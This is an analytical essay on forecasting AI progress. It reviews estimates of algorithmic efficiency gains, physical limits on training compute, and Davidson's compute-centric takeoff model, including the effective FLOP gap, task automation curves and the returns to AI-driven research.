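*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, became the standard reference for language models. It estimates that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold progress a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, a guess of 4-fold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3-fold a year based on the falling prices of open models.

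The three estimates are similar, but the best-known one rests on fragile statistics. Ho's model relied on the false assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower, an objection that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's model also had to separate the effects of compute and algorithms over a period when both were rising together.

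Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another route. Most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the team joined 38 of them into one long scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model m gets a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, which they fit to

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))

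where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They then related capability to training compute F by

C = k ln F + b

where b now stands for the quality of the algorithms and k for how much capability extra compute brings. To find k without mixing in better algorithms, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share data and methods. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

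This estimate is very sensitive to k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama. The first two give 5-fold and 4-fold yearly progress. Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, because its larger versions gained less from their extra compute and the formula therefore attributes more of the overall improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust that result but found no good reason to leave it out, so their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

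The highest estimates measure how fast the compute needed to *match an existing model* falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates this rate for 2023 to 2025. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Individual slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two or three models. Critics pointed out that newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks and often use more compute when answering. The researcher expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

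Matching a strong model is easier than building the first one, because later developers can train smaller models on its output and know that the goal is reachable. A forecast like Davidson's needs the rate for the leading developer, who has no stronger model to copy, so the 60-fold figure would be the wrong input even if it were exact.

Epoch AI's review found published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting training done after the initial run. None of the published estimates fully captures that later training, which teaches models to reason through problems, among other things. The figure of 3 that produces totals of 11 or 12 is thus near the low end of current opinion, though still more than twice Cotra's yearly multiple.

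### Where the gains come from

If efficiency had improved ten-fold each year in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the later model would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI's reviewer finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. There are two likely explanations, and both matter for predicting whether the gains will continue.

Some algorithmic improvements save more compute at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models while removing one innovation at a time. Most innovations each saved less than half the compute. Together, the innovations gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho's 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

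In Epoch AI's reading of the experiments, the advantage of Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, over LSTMs, an older type, grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the advantage is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

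On this account, much of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from a couple of old ones, which yield larger gains as developers spend more on compute. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Transformers with a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each input. Relative to an LSTM, their efficiency grows 63% a year as developers scale them up, but relative to an ordinary Transformer, it stays constant at twice as high.

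This is a problem for the growth identity, which treats software and compute as separate factors. Multiplying them still describes the past correctly, because compute did grow. But a forecaster who assumes slower compute growth and keeps the rate of software progress the same will overstate the growth of effective compute.

However, the evidence is thin, because the largest networks in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Scale also cannot explain the most recent progress, since Epoch AI's reviewer notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute.

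Better data explains that recent progress more easily. Developers now filter web text heavily, generate training material with other models and pay specialist firms billions of dollars for examples and practice environments. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from the output of a teacher model, kept 97% of the teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from the same years. Read naively, the results suggest that better data engineering produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, though the article warns about this reading. Gains of this kind require more good data, or models able to make it, rather than ever larger training runs.

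### What could slow the growth

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If they grew five-fold a year, they would be about 3,000 times larger by 2030, at about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra's prices have a dollar buying 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and twice as much every 2.5 years after that. At these prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $250 million in 2025, and one of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $190 billion in 2030.

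That is almost exactly Cotra's ceiling, which Davidson puts at around $200 billion. In her model, spending grows only 3% a year after reaching it. Davidson lets spending rise to 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion, but if it kept its earlier pace, it would reach that limit little more than a year after passing Cotra's. Growth this fast reaches any ceiling quickly, which matters more to the forecast than where the ceiling lies.

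Developers can put off the limit for a while by using a larger share of their existing compute for one training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while the company spent about $7 billion on all compute in 2024. Spending all of it on a single model would have allowed a run about 17 times as large, equivalent to about three years of growth in spending, but would have left nothing for experiments or customers. This one-time shift is the single-company version of the rising share of chips in Davidson's model.

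Physical limits arrive at about the same time. As a rough guide, electricity supply starts to limit training runs at around 10²⁹ FLOP, chip production and data at around 10³⁰, and the speed at which chips can exchange data at around 10³¹. If training compute grows five-fold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, developers would reach these levels in about 2029, 2031 and 2032. Power may limit training even more than this suggests. A two-gigawatt data centre filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips, a plausible system for 2028 to 2030, might train a model on 900 times the compute of GPT-4, or between 2 and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about a tenth of what the five-fold trend requires for 2030.

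The severity of the data limit is the least settled of these. Training AI to do every kind of job might require millions of recorded examples of people doing each one, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow very fast progress without stopping it. The argument concerns a period when AI is already doing much of the research, so it is less reassuring about the years before then.

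A hardware slowdown could also slow software progress. If much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, algorithms will improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. Testing new ideas also takes compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from small versions.

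### Growth by 2035

The table shows how many orders of magnitude effective compute would gain if growth slowed after 2030. Through 2030, growth follows the Astral Codex Ten rates of 3.6 for physical compute and 3 for algorithms. After that, spending and FLOP per dollar each double only every three years, as in Davidson's case once the share of chips has stopped rising, and training runs stop getting longer. Algorithms either keep improving at the same rate or slow in the same proportion as physical compute. The figures leave out any speed-up from AI's own research.

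| Course of growth | 2026–2030 | 2031–2035 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pace throughout | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| Physical compute slows, algorithms do not | 5.1 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Both slow | 5.1 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| The 3.6-fold pace assumed earlier | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

The top row is unrealistic because it would require a training run of almost 4 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2035, which exceeds every physical limit above and would cost more than $5 trillion at Cotra's prices. The two slowdown rows end near 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is demanding but not absurd. Even the slower one gains over an order of magnitude more than it would at the pace the forecasters originally assumed. The slower row gets nearly three quarters of its growth before 2031, so if the requirement is within about five orders of magnitude of 2025 systems, a slowdown in 2030 comes too late to matter. If the requirement is higher,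 the slowdown could delay arrival until well past 2035.

The rate of algorithmic progress creates more uncertainty than the slowdown. Over ten years, 2-fold annual progress adds three orders of magnitude to effective compute, and 10-fold adds ten. Both rates lie within the 80% interval that Epoch AI's reviewer gives for software progress today.

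## From training compute to the share of tasks AI can do

A training requirement and a growth rate give a date for AGI, but they do not show what AI can do in the years before. Davidson needs that information because the weaker systems in his simulation help with research and attract money. He therefore adds a second requirement, the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. The ratio between the two requirements is the effective FLOP gap. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and the 20% system takes 10³², the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, and he thinks about one to eight is plausible.

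He illustrates the idea with Hans Moravec's picture of a rising tide slowly flooding a landscape. The area of each piece of land represents what people earn from a task, and its height represents how much training AI needs to do it. The gap is how much further the water must rise to reach the highest peak after it has covered a fifth of the land. If the water rises half an order of magnitude a year, each order of magnitude in the gap adds two years to takeoff, not counting any help from AI itself.

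### Where the estimate of four comes from

The capabilities of AI in 2022 put an upper limit on the gap between the compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and the 10³⁶ FLOP assumed for AI that can do all of them. The largest training run at the time used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 11.5 orders of magnitude below 10³⁶, and the resulting system could do far less than 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson judged that 10²⁷ FLOP would not be enough either, which puts the gap below nine orders of magnitude.

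In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses a rough extrapolation to lower the limit further. He supposes that the AI of 2022 could have added $500 billion a year to the economy, equivalent to 1% of cognitive tasks, and that each doubling of this value takes ten times more training compute. Getting from 1% to 20% takes just over four doublings, so the 20% mark lies above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the gap is below 7.5 orders of magnitude. He takes the doubling rate from market estimates and says he does not know how reliable they are. All these limits also assume that AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP. If it needs only 10³⁰, most of the possible range for the gap disappears and his best guess falls to two or three orders of magnitude, while a requirement of 10³⁸ or more raises it to five or six.

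Another approach is to look at how much AI improves from one generation to the next. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson's impression is that once AI can do 20% of language-based tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do all of them. Together they would take five orders of magnitude more effective compute, or four if developers balance model size and data better than they did for GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares GPT-3 with GPT-4, about two orders of magnitude apart, and finds that improvement smaller than the one needed to go from 20% to 100% of jobs. These are impressions, and people may be bad at judging differences between systems much less intelligent than they are.

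The board game Go at least has a rating scale. About 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and DeepMind's Go program gained 300 to 700 points with each doubling of training compute. At that rate, covering the full range takes four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude more compute. But intermediate amateurs are rarely paid to play, and a range that starts just below professional level is only half as wide.

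Some tasks in the economy are much easier for AI than others. To estimate how much more compute the hardest tasks need, Davidson starts with Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of when successors of GPT-3 would pass various language tests. Finnveden estimated that they would reach 90% on the easiest test with four or five orders of magnitude less compute than on the hardest. Davidson reduces this gap to three, partly because of better training methods, and then adds a guess of two because real work is more varied than language tests, for a total of five. Tasks that AI must learn by trial and error could widen the gap further. The StarCraft program AlphaStar and OpenAI's first GPT model had similar numbers of parameters, but AlphaStar took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-1 about 10¹⁹.

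Evidence from brain size suggests a much smaller gap. Davidson concludes from studies of people that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is 24 steps of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If training compute rises with the square of model size, a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train, which is a gap of two orders of magnitude. If the IQ range is narrower and training compute rises only in proportion to model size, the gap is half an order of magnitude. A comparison between humans and chimpanzees gives a gap of one to two orders of magnitude.

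These calculations extend a modest relationship among ordinary people far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it. They also treat intelligence as a single quantity. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers but do almost nothing else, and AI could plausibly do 20% of paid work while similarly remaining far weaker than people overall. Because the brain comparisons leave out this unevenness, they probably underestimate the gap.

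Practical obstacles could still make the gap small. Most jobs consist of many small tasks, and reorganising a job may not be worthwhile if AI can do only some of them. In Davidson's toy example there are 100 small tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and AI is no help with a job until it can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, it is useless in most jobs until it can do almost 90 of the 100, and by then full automation is close. The definition of "readily", which allows only a year for reorganisation, strengthens the effect. Davidson gives this consideration a lot of weight but doesn't quantify it.

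Horizon length, the delay before a model gets feedback in training, instead suggests a wider gap. If some jobs need training with feedback every ten seconds, and AGI needs training with feedback after a month, that difference alone puts their training compute requirements about five orders of magnitude apart. Davidson gives this argument little weight because he doubts how useful the concept is.

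| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude | Davidson's weight (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | upper limit | 5 |
| Abilities of AI in 2022 | tightens the upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | more than 3, best guess 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | more than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | best guess 2–3, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
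| Animal brain size | best guess 3, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Horizon length | more than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | smaller | 4 |

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft objected to this way of combining the evidence. The gap is between work that is easy for AI and the work that is hardest for it, across the whole economy. Progress at Go is weak evidence of its size, since AI had already beaten every human player while it could barely begin many other kinds of work. The reviewer also regarded the estimates from brains and from language tests as lower bounds, which should not be averaged. If one piece of evidence shows that the gap is at least two and another that it is at least four, the answer is at least four. The extra compute for trial-and-error learning might also come on top of the spread among language tasks, which would take the total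 past eight.

The reviewer is right about lower bounds, and correcting the error would raise the estimate. But nobody has measured how much the difficulty of partial automation lowers the estimate, so four, a judgement in the middle of a very wide range, may still be about right.

### The automation curve

The simulation needs a requirement for every share of tasks, including those below 20%. Readers can check how it gets them, because Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* links to the code as well as the playground. In the code, "top" is the AGI requirement, and every other point depends on a quantity called "unit", the seventh root of the gap:

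unit = gap^(1/7)

A gap of 10⁴ makes *unit* about 3.7, and a gap of 10⁷ makes it 10. The table shows the requirements for both gaps, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The last column uses a critic's alternative curve for the larger gap.

| Share of tasks | Formula | Top 10³⁶, gap 10⁴ | Top 10³⁹, gap 10⁷ | Alternative, top 10³⁹, gap 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | top / unit^4 | 5.2 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ | 5.1 × 10³⁶ |
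| 20% | top / unit^7 | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | top / unit^8.5 | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 5% | top / unit^9.5 | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |

Suppose a forecaster starts with Davidson's values and then decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more training compute than he thought. He raises the AGI requirement to 10³⁹ and the gap to 10⁷, which keeps the 20% requirement at 10³². But the larger gap stretches the whole curve, including the part below 20%, so the 5% requirement falls by a factor of 12 even though he has learned nothing new about the easy tasks. AI then reaches wake-up, at 6% of tasks, about 2.5 years sooner, and the faster investment that follows also starts sooner.

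A wider gap can lower the compute needed to train AI that can do 5% of tasks, even when the AGI requirement rises. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo prefers an AGI requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a gap of 100. Changing these to 10³³ FLOP and 10⁵ raises the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks but lowers the 5% requirement from about 5.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The critic's alternative removes the link by setting the compute needed for AI to do 10% of tasks at about 14% of the 20% requirement, and the 5% requirement at about 4% of it, whatever the gap. These fractions reproduce Davidson's curve at his best guesses. When the forecaster revises his estimate for the hardest tasks, wake-up no longer moves, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

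The choice of curve also matters if the last step to AGI turns out to be easy. Suppose a 20% system still takes 10³² FLOP to train, but a clever technique then turns it into AGI with almost no extra training. Davidson's curve puts all the requirements near 10³² FLOP, which delays wake-up by three years and brings AGI forward by only a little over one. On the alternative curve, the date of wake-up doesn't change and AGI comes 3.4 years earlier.

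Davidson replies that if tasks bunch together above the 20% mark, they should also bunch together below it, other things being equal. This is reasonable, because a wide gap means that some tasks are far easier for AI than others, and there is no obvious reason for this unevenness to stop at 20%. But the argument supports only some connection between the two ranges, and using a seventh root sets the strength of that connection without any evidence. Davidson also expects the climb from about 1% to 20% to take at least roughly as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as the climb from 20% to 100%, but in the code it takes less than half as many.

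The alternative is also partly arbitrary. With the larger gap, its 50% requirement is about fifty times higher than Davidson's, so nearly five of the seven orders of magnitude fall between 20% and 50%. The critic offered it to expose the assumption and did not claim it was the right curve.

### Does a slower takeoff bring AGI forward?

Davidson claims that, for a fixed training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. This depends on a wide gap, which lets AI start helping with research sooner. In his experiments with the model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

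The shape of the curve accounts for part of this effect. If the AGI requirement stays at 10³⁶ and the gap widens from 10⁴ to 10⁷, the 5% requirement drops by about four orders of magnitude. Three of these follow from the wider gap itself and would remain on the critic's curve. The fourth comes from the link between the two ends. Davidson's curve therefore exaggerates how much sooner a wider gap brings wake-up, but a wider gap would still bring useful AI sooner without the link.

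A more serious problem is that the result comes from changing only the gap, when whatever slows takeoff in the real world may change other inputs too. If companies find it hard to fit AI into their work, for example, AI labour makes up less well for the tasks that only people can do, and companies may want only models that are cheap to run. The critic represented this by widening the gap to 10⁷, making it harder to substitute one kind of labour for another, and ruling out long computation at run time. The simulation then produced a slower takeoff and later AGI, although the training requirement was unchanged.

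A shortage of data could have the same effect. AI might automate the easy tasks quickly, but the data needed to train it on the rest might not be available for years, and disappointed investors might put their money elsewhere in the meantime.

Davidson lists one such case among his limitations. His simulation has no delay between developing an AI and using it, and he says that adding one would make both takeoff slower and AGI later. He expects such delays to be short in AI research and chip production, which face fewer regulations and don't have to win over distrustful customers. If he is right, this objection weakens his result only slightly, though a shortage of data would still undermine it.

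The claim therefore holds for one cause of slow takeoff, a large difference in difficulty between the tasks AI learns first and those it learns last. People who see AI automating easy work while harder work lags behind can't conclude that AGI will come early without knowing why the harder work lags.

### Thinking longer instead of training more

So far each share of tasks has had a single training requirement. But a model can often do better without more training if it uses more compute at run time. For example, it can generate many answers and submit the best one. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. If training compute rises with the square of model size, as in Davidson's brain calculation, 100 times as much compute at run time would replace about 900 times as much in training.

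Developers in the simulation have plenty of compute for running models. A training run of 10³⁶ FLOP that lasts 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, needs hardware that performs 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Davidson assumes that running one AGI takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so the same hardware could afterwards run 10 trillion copies, over a thousand for every person alive. Developers could instead stop at a smaller training run and use the spare capacity to let a weaker model think longer. In one of Davidson's examples, they train with only 10³⁴ FLOP and then use enough compute to run 100 billion full AGIs. Because the model is weaker, they might get the output of only one billion AGIs.

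Davidson thinks this exchange could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. Switching it on moves his best-guess date for AGI about five years earlier. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, that shift is roughly equivalent to lowering the requirement by 2.5 orders of magnitude, which is near the top of his one-to-three range. The reviewer, who read a version of the model with the exchange switched off, wanted it switched on because the results were so sensitive to it, and calculated that it could lower the requirement by at most about three orders of magnitude.

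The tradeoff helps less if AGI takes less compute to train. If training requires 10³¹ FLOP and each copy needs the same compute to run as before, the training hardware could run only 100 million copies, too few to replace the world's workers even without giving each copy 100 times as long to think. The five-year gain therefore applies mainly to scenarios with a high training requirement, in which AGI would otherwise come late.

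Since around 2024, developers have applied the idea in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models build on chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its intermediate steps. The reviewer had already called chain of thought a qualitative advance that measurements of algorithmic efficiency miss, and thought that another such trick might lead to AGI within a few years. Extra computation at run time has proved useful enough for developers to build products around it.

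It is unclear how much training the extra thinking can replace. Developers also give reasoning models additional training in how to reason, so comparing them with older models mixes the two effects. A clean test would take one model, vary only how long it thinks, and find how much larger a training run would produce the same improvement. The answer probably differs between tasks, because choosing the best of 100 solutions requires a way to recognise a good one. A computer can often check a program or a proof automatically, but a company may need years to find out whether a business strategy was sound.

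If longer thinking helps mainly with work that is easy to check, it lowers the training compute required for that work but leaves the requirement for the hardest tasks almost unchanged. In Davidson's terms, the gap would widen, and full automation would directly come forward by less than five years. The indirect effect through AI research could still be large, because that research involves a lot of code that computers can test and has many benchmarks for measuring progress.

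## How AI speeds up its own development

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, AI starts to speed up its own development well before it can do every job. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe three feedback loops, through better algorithms, cheaper computation and higher investment.

### One step of the simulation

The simulation repeats the same calculation at each small time step. At one step, for example, the largest training run might have just reached 10³² FLOP of effective compute, enough, on Davidson's best guess, for AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks.

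1. The program multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute in the largest run, here 10³² FLOP.
2. It looks up how many tasks AI can now do. That is 20% for the general economy, but research tasks need slightly less training compute, so AI may already do 40% of those. The program also checks that there are enough chips to run the AI at the necessary scale, which is rarely a problem.
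3. People stop doing the automated tasks and spread out over the remaining ones. The program divides workers, equipment and compute between ordinary production, hardware research and software research.
4. It calculates how much each of these three activities produces.
5. New research improves software and FLOP per dollar, and economic growth raises spending on training. The next step therefore begins with a larger run.

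Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* calls the three calculations in step 4 the core of the model. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and total factor productivity (TFP), a multiplier for everything else that makes an economy productive. Without refinements such as the delay between designing a chip and producing it, production and research come down to four equations:

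N = (Σ wᵢ (Lᵢ + Cᵢ)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

output = TFP × (a K^s + (1 − a) N^s)^(1/s)

software ∝ (cumulative software research)^1.25

FLOP per dollar ∝ (cumulative hardware research)^5

Here Lᵢ is the human labour on task i, and Cᵢ is the AI labour, which is zero if AI can't do the task. The weight wᵢ reflects the task's importance, and N is the combined result of all the cognitive work. K is physical equipment, and a is its weight. The numbers ρ and s set how easily one input can substitute for another. The program applies the output equation separately to goods and services, hardware research and software research. In software research, K stands for the computers on which researchers run experiments.

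Wake-up, at 6% of tasks, speeds up investment in research. In Davidson's model, the labour and equipment in hardware research grow about 4% a year before wake-up and 17% afterwards. Growth in human labour for software research rises less, from about 20% a year to 25%. Compute makes more difference to software research than the added labour, because the share of the world's compute that runs AIs on it climbs quickly to a cap of about 20%. Economic growth has a gentler effect. If AI raises output growth from about 3% a year to 7%, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

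These rates are guesses about how investors will behave. Davidson considers it a significant weakness that he doesn't model the incentives of firms, which might cut their budgets if AI products earned less than they had hoped. He also assumes that people switch tasks instantly, so nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. He finds this reasonable for a coding assistant that speeds up part of a job, but wrong for an AI that takes over a whole occupation such as trucking. He doesn't expect AI to take over AI research one whole job at a time, so he thinks the error has little effect on takeoff.

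### How unautomated tasks hold back the rest

Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. AI produces at least as much on its tasks as people did, or it would not have replaced them. Since both halves can double, total output doubles. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x).

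Developers can then run far more AIs than there were workers, but the gain is limited if work on other tasks grows more slowly. For example, ten times as many house drawings are of limited use with only twice as many builders. The equation for N, a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, expresses this limit through ρ. If ρ is 1, extra work on one task fully makes up for less work on another. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest task determines the total. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5.

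The upper limit follows from the equation. Let all tasks have equal weight, and let people start with one unit of labour on each. After automation they have 1/(1−x) units on each of the tasks left to them. As AI labour grows without limit, the automated tasks drop out of the sum, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. That leaves

output multiple = ((1−x) × (1/(1−x))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

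With ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, so the upper limit is the cube of the lower one. The last column shows how much smaller the upper limit would be if tasks were harder to substitute.

| Share automated | Lower limit | Upper limit, ρ = −0.5 | Upper limit, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 16 |

The same formula applies to research, where "output" means the research done in a year. Automating the first fifth of tasks at most doubles the pace of research, while going from half to three quarters can multiply it by eight. Most of the acceleration therefore comes in the later stages of automation. The acceleration also depends heavily on ρ, for which Davidson has only what he calls "weakly-relevant" evidence.

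Physical equipment is another limit, since even unlimited AGIs can't build houses without machines and materials. In the summary of his work, Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs with today's equipment would raise world output about six-fold, while the full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a figure of about four-fold. His corresponding figure for hardware research is about 100-fold, so equipment limits the economy far more than it limits hardware research.

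### Diminishing returns to research

Further improvements to a technology take more research because people tend to find the easier ones first. Davidson measures this effect by how many times a technology's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research on it. His figures are 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware. Doubling software efficiency therefore takes 74% more cumulative research (2^0.8 = 1.74), while doubling FLOP per dollar takes only 15% more.

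If the amount of research per year stayed constant, each software doubling would take 74% longer than the one before. Progress has stayed steady because the number of researchers kept growing. Hardware has much better returns, but if growth in annual spending suddenly jumps from 5% to 17% a year, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% growth.

Automation works faster because it can multiply annual research almost at once. It also multiplies the effect of hiring, so if human investment doubles research input and AI doubles it again, input quadruples. Suppose cumulative software research is growing 25% a year, which by Davidson's estimate doubles software every 2.2 years. If AI triples annual research, the cumulative total grows at 75% a year and software doubles in about nine months. The speedup then fades as the cumulative total grows, unless annual research keeps rising.

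Davidson also includes a penalty for working in parallel. A hundred researchers can't do in one year what ten could do in ten years, since they duplicate one another's work and often need to see one result before planning the next experiment. If tripling the effort counts as only 3^0.7, or about 2.2, times as much, the nine months in the example become about a year.

The estimate of returns for software is given to two decimal places, but it is much less precise than that. It combines a doubling time that Davidson deliberately set on the slow side with an estimate of research spending that he calls shaky. In the data people use for such estimates, effort and progress have both risen smoothly, so it is hard to tell how much one caused the other.

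### Takeoff from eight years to three

Davidson begins with a toy calculation in which people see what AI can do and invest more, but nobody uses AI for research. Developers quickly cover one of the gap's four orders of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. They cover the other three at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years.

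Under the same assumptions, the full simulation produces a takeoff of about twelve years, longer than in the toy version because it includes bottlenecks and complications that the toy version ignored. When the simulation also includes AI doing research and adding to economic output, takeoff shortens to about five years.

The task formula gives a reasonable check on that reduction. If AI takes over tasks at an even rate as developers cross the gap, and progress speeds up by the lower limit, 1/(1−x), the crossing takes half as long, because the area under 1−x between 0 and 1 is one half. With the upper limit, 1/(1−x)³, it takes a quarter as long. Automation should therefore make the crossing two to four times faster, and in the simulation it is about 2.5 times faster.

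Most of the acceleration comes near the end. The table shows median doubling times from the Monte Carlo runs:

| Years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | FLOP per dollar doubles in | Software doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

The five-year figure uses Davidson's best guess for every input. When he draws the inputs at random in 10,000 runs, the median falls to about three years, for two reasons. Runs with a low training requirement for AGI can't have a wide gap, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens takeoff to about four years. In some runs, research is also much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which removes another year. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly longer median of 3.6 years.

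The median takeoff in the simulation lasts three years, with 10% of runs shorter than 0.8 years and 10% longer than 12.5. With the alternative distribution centred on 10³¹ FLOP, the median is 1.7 years. Davidson's own median is also three years, but he widens the range to between 0.3 and 20 years. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. Otherwise, he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulation, because collecting data and deploying new systems take time.

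### Software progress without more chips

Chips take years to design and factories take years to build, but a company can start using a better algorithm as soon as its researchers find one. If AI did all the research, AI progress might accelerate through software improvements alone. Davidson thought this more likely than not. He expected AGI to increase the cognitive work on software more than tenfold, so that the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI would take a month or less, and superintelligence would follow within a year.

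Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research. Call the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research r. With the chips fixed, software that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done each month doubles. But the next software doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

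2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. At Davidson's value of 1.25, it takes 13% less time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% more time than the one before, and the burst of progress gradually dies down.

The calculation leaves out experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include them by making research depend on both cognitive labour L and computing power for experiments C:

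research = L^α × C^(1−α)

growth of software S per unit of time = research^λ × S^(1−β)

They leave out constants that only set the starting speed. The exponent λ is the penalty for parallel work, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. With C fixed and L proportional to S, the *percentage* growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β). It rises over time only if λα is greater than β, so in their version

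r = λα / β

If Davidson's 1.25 describes the returns when labour and experiments grow together, the returns to labour alone are 1.25α, where α is labour's share. Progress then accelerates only if α exceeds 0.8.

Companies' spending gives an indirect estimate of α. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a company that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to how much it contributes. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If α is a third, r is about 0.4, far below the threshold.

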